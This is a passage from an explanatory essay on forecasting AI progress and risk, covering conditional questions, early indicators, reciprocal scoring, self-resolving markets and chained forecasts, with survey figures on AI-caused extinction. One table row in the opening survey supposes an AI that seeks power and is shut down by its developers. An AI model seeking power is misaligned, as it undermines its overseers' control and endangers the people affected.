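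Eight superforecasters first rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers used these ratings, along with those of colleagues standing in for the experts, to shorten the list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and 11 experts each answered some of them. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts at 17%. The table gives the average value of some of the questions as a share of the maximum.

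| Question | Due by | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI kills over a million people and the response is judged ineffective | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, travel, housing or other basics | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI that sought power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
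| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| No AGI exists that passes tests of alignment | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| A computer passes the Kapor–Kurzweil Turing test | 2030 | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The Turing test question came from Metaculus. Both groups thought the outcome was quite uncertain, but learning it would not have changed either group's forecast on the larger issue much.

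To compare their method with existing practice, McCaslin and colleagues had the superforecasters rate ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions due later, they were eleven times as informative, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.10).

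The nine-fold difference is weak evidence for the method. The researchers had filtered their own questions, partly using ratings from the same eight people, but chose the platform questions for popularity. One superforecaster also had a large effect on the result. They gave the 2030 question about voting and travel only a 0.5% chance of resolving yes, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it did. That answer was worth 25% of the maximum, while the other seven people averaged about 0.5%. Without it, the interview questions would still be roughly six times as informative as the platform ones.

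The ratings were also unstable. In the one-minute round, the question about deep learning revenue had a value of zero based on each superforecaster's answers, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the longer survey. More fundamentally, the measure shows how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much the event should change them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve.

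### Earlier scores for the same vague question

An indicator can be used to score forecasters before the final question is due. In the example, someone who gave the indicator 40% gets a Brier score in 2030 of 0.36 if it happened and 0.16 if it didn't. But this score doesn't test the conditional forecasts of 80% and 35%. A second forecaster could also give the indicator 40%, but put human-level AI at 60% if it happens and 48% if it doesn't. Both would get the same score in 2030, and their overall forecasts for 2045 would both round to 53%. Their disagreement about how much the indicator changes the chance of human-level AI shows only in their conditional forecasts.

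Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* grades a set of short-range forecasts. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, the score started at 0.60, the median forecast was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems, the score started at 55%, forecasters expected 88%, and the result was 80.9%. These forecasts were good, given how much the scores rose. Their accuracy is some reason to listen to the same people on AI's effects over the next 15 years, but it doesn't test those predictions.

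The indicator also doesn't make "human-level AI" any clearer. Someone in 2045 still has to decide which humans and which tasks count. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the graders in 2045 say "true" 80% of the time if human-level AI has arrived and 10% of the time if it hasn't. The forecaster should then report 66% if the indicator happens and 34.5% if it doesn't, instead of 80% and 35%. Because the final question is vague, even a perfectly clear indicator now lowers the expected Brier score by only 0.024, about half as much as before.

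### Asking what follows a named event

Conditional questions can also remove the vague term from the forecast. Someone might ask, "If Metaculus's question on general AI resolves by the end of 2035, will fewer than half of American adults have a job five years later?" The condition is that question's resolution, so forecasters don't have to agree that a system which passes its four tests is AGI. A resolution council's ruling could serve as the condition in the same way.

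Metaculus' *5 years after AGI* is a series of questions about what the world will look like after AGI. Unless otherwise stated, the questions are also conditional on AGI not having caused human extinction. In mid-2026, the median forecast was that 39.7% of the relevant US population would be employed five years after AGI, compared with roughly 60% in 2025. Such questions avoid the dispute over what counts as AGI only if they specify the definition or ruling that starts the five years. They also don't address when AGI will arrive, which is the subject of the prediction "human-level AI by 2045."

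In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 instead of using the word "AGI". They asked economists and other groups what would follow from each. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same name. If progress was rapid, they expected annual economic growth of 3.5% by 2050 and a fall in labour force participation from 62% to 55%.

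The conditional forecasts helped to separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Differences between the scenarios accounted for only 5.2% of the variance in forecasts, according to a thread quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Karger and colleagues concluded that economists and other experts disagree mainly about the economic effects, and much less about the speed of AI progress. A single question about whether AI will transform the economy would have combined the two disagreements.

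But the scenarios also contain vague terms. The rapid scenario includes books of "2025-Pulitzer-caliber", a criterion much like one in the bet between Marcus and Brundage. Respondents also had to choose the scenario that fitted best "on balance". Two economists could therefore imagine quite different AI systems while answering the same question, and some apparent disagreement about economics may be disagreement about what the scenario means.

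### When a condition comes true early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants thought AI wouldn't do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

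Taken literally, the conditional forecast implied that the median expert should now say about 1.5%. But Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median in a later survey was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different mixes of participants and slightly different questions, so this doesn't prove that anyone failed to update. However, the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have made the probability higher. One possible explanation is that the condition didn't say when or how AI would pass the test, so people who expected this to happen in the 2030s had imagined a system more capable than o3 in other ways as well.

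Parry and colleagues also tested whether people change their minds when they learn an indicator's result. The indicator was a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. The 77 forecasters expected 27% of the novices with access to AI to complete the three main tasks, and 12% of those with only the internet. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%, respectively. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again three months later, 26 lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

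The change was in the expected direction, but the forecasters also saw each other's predictions, so the trial may not have caused all of it. Still, the trial made it possible to grade forecasters in a way that the outbreak forecasts hardly could. If no outbreak happens in 2028, forecasts of 0.3% and 0.2% will get Brier scores of 0.000009 and 0.000004. Predictions about the trial were further apart, with superforecasters' medians at 16% with AI and 8% without, and virologists' at 40% and 30%.

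### Unscored branches and rare conditions

At least one branch of every conditional pair goes unscored, so forecasters have little reason to research a branch whose condition is unlikely. Suppose research would improve a conditional forecast's Brier score by 0.04. The expected gain is 0.016 if the condition has a 40% chance of being met, but only 0.0008 if it has a 2% chance.

An organiser can multiply the rewards on the unlikely branch by 50, but this makes the rewards depend more on luck, as it does in a decision market. Reciprocal scoring, which scores people against other forecasters, would avoid the wait for the condition. McCaslin and colleagues paid a fixed sum for completing the survey, so people were paid even if the condition never came true, but they weren't rewarded for accuracy. The survey also excluded events with a probability below 10%, although interviewees still tended to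 suggest dramatic, improbable ones.

Long waits probably discourage forecasters too. In mid-2026 a Metaculus question about the highest score on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark before 2027 had drawn 755, more than twice as many as the one about the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put four of the study's best indicators into conditional pairs with the extinction question, in a series that ends in 2100.

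Conditional forecasts are also easy to get wrong. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance, and extinction a 20% chance if it happens, can't consistently put the overall risk of extinction at 1%, because this one route already accounts for 2%. Many of the superforecasters made this kind of mistake at first. The survey software checked for it and prompted them to revise their answers, but consistent answers can still be inaccurate.

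### Conditions that are not causes

Metaculus points out that two events can be linked because a third factor drives both. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is dangerous. Governments pass a strict safety law 80% of the time if AI is dangerous and 20% of the time if it isn't. Without the law, the risk of a disaster is 10% if AI is dangerous and 1% if it isn't. The law reduces both risks by 40%, to 6% and 0.6%.

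| Condition | Chance that AI is dangerous | Chance of a disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The law passes | 80% | 4.9% |
| The law doesn't pass | 20% | 2.8% |

Both conditional forecasts are correct, but anyone who read them as estimates of the law's effect would conclude that the law makes disasters more likely. McCaslin and colleagues didn't require their indicators to be causes, which is reasonable for warning signs. But the same indicator can then mean different things to different people. On average, experts thought that no aligned AGI by 2070 would raise the risk of extinction, while superforecasters thought it would lower the risk. The superforecasters may have taken the lack of aligned AGI as a sign that nobody had built AGI at all.

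Researchers can ask forecasters to estimate a policy's effect directly. Karger and colleagues did this for six policies, and economists estimated that retraining workers would raise labour force participation by one percentage point if AI progress was rapid. Even if the government adopted the policy, nobody could score that estimate just by observing the outcome, because they could not also observe the economy without the policy. A randomised trial can measure such effects, but only for interventions that researchers can assign at random.

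### Indicators that become targets

An indicator, like a published benchmark, can stop being informative once people optimize for it. The virology test that o3 did well on is one of the three most common public benchmarks in AI companies' biological risk evaluations, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. A company could train a model for the test, or it might prefer a low score if a high one would lead to restrictions.

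In the earlier example, suppose developers start aiming at the 2030 indicator, which raises its chance of success from 40% to 70% without making human-level AI more likely. If the extra successes come from a typical sample of the cases where the indicator would otherwise have failed, a success raises the forecast for 2045 to 61% instead of 80%. The indicator's value falls from 0.049 to 0.014 Brier points.

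A failure would still lower the forecast to 35%, because developers who tried to reach the target and missed would be at least as far from human-level AI as before. Forecasters can allow for this if they know people are aiming at the indicator. An organiser can also choose indicators that are harder to reach by narrow training, such as the trial with novices. However, an eight-week laboratory study costs far more than another run of a multiple-choice test.

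## Scoring a forecast against other forecasts

Conditional questions allow some forecasts to be scored earlier, but a forecast for 2045 still can't be scored until its outcome is known, and an estimate of a policy's effect may never have an outcome to check it against. An organiser can reward forecasters sooner by paying them to predict what other careful forecasters will say.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea with a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If each forecaster expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes the Schelling point.

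### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, turned this into a procedure:

1. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records.
2. The organiser divides them into teams. Members can share evidence within a team but can't communicate with the other team.
3. Each person submits a forecast.
4. The organiser pays each person according to the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. The smaller the distance, the larger the prize.

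Someone who says 70% when the other team's median is 60% therefore gets a penalty of 0.01, and nobody has to know the outcome.

Scoring forecasters against each other risks rewarding them for agreeing on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine asking Anna, Bob and Charlie how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. If all three say zero, none of them gains by changing alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they can match her only by doing it too, provided that careful work leads all three to the same number.

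Karger and colleagues also discuss ways the method could go wrong. Forecasters might shade their answers towards biases they expect in the other team, though this is less of a risk if that team's members have a good calibration record. Friends on different teams might collude, so the organiser should keep membership anonymous or use more than two teams.

Private information is a harder problem, because a forecaster who finds an obscure article has no reason to use it if the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams rarely miss anything. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But if each has only a 1% chance, the whole team misses it 60% of the time. Whoever finds it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median.

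### Tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions about COVID-19, oil and share prices, the weather and earthquakes, all of which would resolve at the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three groups and added a fourth group of superforecasters. In the table, error is in standard deviations from the control group's mean, and lower is better.

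| Group | People | How to win a $100 prize | Median error | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 433 | By lottery | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Ordinary scoring | 423 | Be close to the outcome | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Be close to the superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Not comparable | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

People trying to match the superforecasters did about as well as those trying to match the outcome (p = 0.40), and better than the control group (p = 0.001).

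On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, the group with ordinary scoring did better (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03). But this measure added up the squared distances between the outcome and five points in the range, so people could improve their expected score by making their ranges too narrow. The group with ordinary scoring typically gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions, which may explain its advantage.

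The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to put effort into their forecasts. It doesn't test whether the method works on vague questions, because everyone could tell what a maximum temperature in Central Park meant.

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used the method on questions that could never resolve. Two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly for 2020, with a correlation of 0.83. But they badly underestimated the death tolls without any new policy, which could be checked for both 2020 and 2021. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the United States reported almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by late September.

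Afterwards, seven of the 19 people who completed an anonymous survey admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs. They estimated that the average difference was about 15%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which included the question about Nick Bostrom, ran from June to October and had 169 participants, made up of superforecasters and subject experts. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%. The tournament paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, a skill the institute calls intersubjective accuracy.

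The forecasters who scored best this way expected a much lower risk of extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the top fifth of superforecasters put it at 0.4% and the bottom fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

One explanation is that the best predictors understood their opponents' arguments better and had good reasons to reject the alarming ones. Another is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Someone who gives extinction a 32% chance would overestimate other people's forecasts, because most are far lower. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the strongest believers in AI risk did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts of it. This could account for the high estimates among the bottom fifth of predictors, but it doesn't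 explain why the best predictors gave estimates below their own groups' medians. Even so, someone can know what other people think about extinction without knowing how likely it is.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. On AI, both groups had expected too little, as the Forecasting Research Institute found when it compared the probabilities they had given to what happened:

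| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, the 57-subject exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group, so an organiser who chose a reference panel by overall record could easily have chosen one that was badly wrong about AI. Short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risk, so an organiser can't use it to decide whether the panel that estimates 1% or the one that estimates 6% should be the standard.

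An earlier experiment, in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023, found the same weakness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were best calibrated. The review recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, partly to learn which kinds of forecaster deserve more weight on long-range questions. Results from these tournaments would be a better basis for choosing a reference panel for AI than a record of forecasting elections and oil prices.

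### Losing to someone who copies the consensus

The Olympiad question shows how scoring against a mistaken panel can penalize a better forecaster. Suppose that in 2022 someone who knew AI research unusually well gave AI a 30% chance of winning gold by July 2025, while someone who knew nothing about the field guessed 2.3%, the same as the superforecasters.

| | Forecast | Reciprocal penalty in 2022 | Brier score in 2025 |
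| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the consensus | 2.3% | 0 | 0.95 |
| Knows more | 30% | 0.077 | 0.49 |

The copier gets a perfect reciprocal score but does about twice as badly once the outcome is known. A well-informed forecaster who cared only about the prize would also have said 2.3%, and readers would not have learned that someone expected faster progress.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes scoring forecasts against other forecasts to supplement ordinary accuracy scores on topics that resist objective scoring. This works well for a question due in three years, because the Brier score eventually corrects the mistake if a forecaster who copies the others has outscored a more accurate one. On a question about 2045, the copier would keep the better record for two decades.

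### Self-resolving markets

A market can give the reference forecaster more information than a separate panel would have. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which people forecast one at a time. Each forecaster sees all the earlier forecasts and adds whatever they know. The market has a small chance of stopping after each forecast, and the last forecast is used in place of the outcome.

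Most people's pay depends on how much closer they moved the market to that final forecast. If the previous forecast was *p*, yours is *q* and the final one is *r*, you receive

*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

A forecaster who moves the market from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 80% and loses 0.17 if it is 40%. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so a crowd earns nothing if everyone gives the same number with little thought.

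The last forecast serves as the reference because the person making it has seen everyone else's forecasts, so nobody in the market should know more. But being scored against it gives the people just before them a reason to lie. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market is at 50%, and the first forecaster has evidence that should move it to either 49% or 99%. The second forecaster, whose forecast is the reference, has almost no evidence of their own. If the first forecaster's evidence supports 49%, an honest report receives a logarithmic penalty of 0.69. Falsely reporting 99% leads the second forecaster to report about 99% too, which reduces the first forecaster's penalty to about 0.06.

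The market therefore scores people only if enough others forecast after them for the independent evidence to reduce the effect of a lie. The last *k* people receive a flat fee instead. Because the market stops at random, people can't know when they forecast that they will be in this final group. If the chance of stopping after each forecast is 1 in 50 and *k* is 10, the market averages 50 forecasts, and each person has an 82% chance of being scored.

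Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, if everyone else is honest, honesty is the best strategy under these assumptions:

- Everyone reasons perfectly about probabilities, cares only about average winnings, and knows that this is true of the others.
- Everyone would have the same probability if they had the same evidence.
- Different evidence leads to different forecasts, so others can work out from a forecast what its author knew.
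- People's evidence is independent once the true answer is fixed.
- Nobody's evidence is almost worthless or almost conclusive.

The second and fourth assumptions are unrealistic for forecasts of AGI. Experts who have read the same papers still disagree, and their evidence overlaps. Honest reporting is also not the only stable result, since everyone could in theory swap the meanings of yes and no.

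*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) criticises a simpler version, an ordinary prediction market that pays out at its own final price. It calls such a market a bubble because nothing outside it gives the shares value. In one market on whether scientific studies would replicate, the replications took so long that the organisers paid out at the final prices, and the market was later found to be right about 75% of them. But the traders had expected the replication results to decide their winnings, so their accuracy doesn't show that a market without an outcome works. Unlike the simpler market, Srinivasan and colleagues' design has a proof behind it, but they say it most needs experiments.

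### Chained forecasts

Forecasters can also predict a later forecast. For example, a group in 2026 would predict a 2030 group's forecast of whether human-level AI will arrive by 2045. The 2030 group would predict a 2040 group's forecast, and the 2040 group would predict the outcome. Each group waits for its score only until the next group makes its forecast, except the last, which waits for the outcome.

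In the earlier example, a forecaster gave an indicator due in 2030 a 40% chance of happening, and expected to forecast 80% if it did and 35% if it didn't. Weighted by their chances, those later forecasts average 53%, which is also the forecaster's probability today. If people in 2030 will use their evidence well, 53% is therefore the best prediction of their forecast. But a forecaster who expects them to be ten points too optimistic should report 63%, and anyone predicting that report would have to allow for this too.

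Chained forecasts give well-informed people a better chance of scoring well than reciprocal scoring does, because evidence can arrive between one forecast and the next. In early 2020, Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI was around 2051. Someone who said 2035 would have been 16 years from the median, while someone who copied it would have been off by zero. By February 2021 the median was 2036, so the first person would have been off by one year and the second by 15. By December 2024 it was 2026, and they would have been off by nine and 25 years respectively. The question is still open, so these scores could reward someone for anticipating a change of opinion that later proves mistaken.

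### Agreeing on an answer without agreeing on the question

None of these methods defines "human-level AI." Suppose every forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2045, and a 30% chance that it will also be able to do most physical work by then. They agree about the technology, but their forecasts for "human-level AI" could still differ if they define the term differently.

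If both teams in a reciprocal tournament think the question is only about office work, everyone forecasts 80% and gets a perfect score, even if the question's author meant to include physical work, which would lower the forecast to 30%. If only one team includes physical work, the forecasts are 80% and 30%, and everyone gets a penalty of 0.25 because the teams read the question differently. A forecaster who thinks the other team is equally likely to use either meaning does best by reporting 55%, which isn't anyone's probability for either kind of AI.

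In a self-resolving market, the last forecaster's interpretation of the question affects everyone else's pay. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final forecasts, which would limit the damage from one forecaster's eccentric interpretation but not from one that all the final forecasters share. Their proof assumes that the question has a true answer, which a question about "human-level AI" may lack if the term is undefined.

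In a chain, people may also use the term differently by the next link. Forecasters in 2026 would have to predict what people in 2030 will mean by "human-level" as well as what they will know about AI.

Karger and colleagues mention a variant that could help, in which forecasters predict what each of several schools of thought will say. An organiser could assign one panel to each meaning of "human-level AI" and ask forecasters to predict each panel's median. In the example, forecasters would report 80% and 30% separately. But the organiser would first have to write down both meanings, and could then ask an ordinary question about each, using the panels only to score forecasts before 2045.
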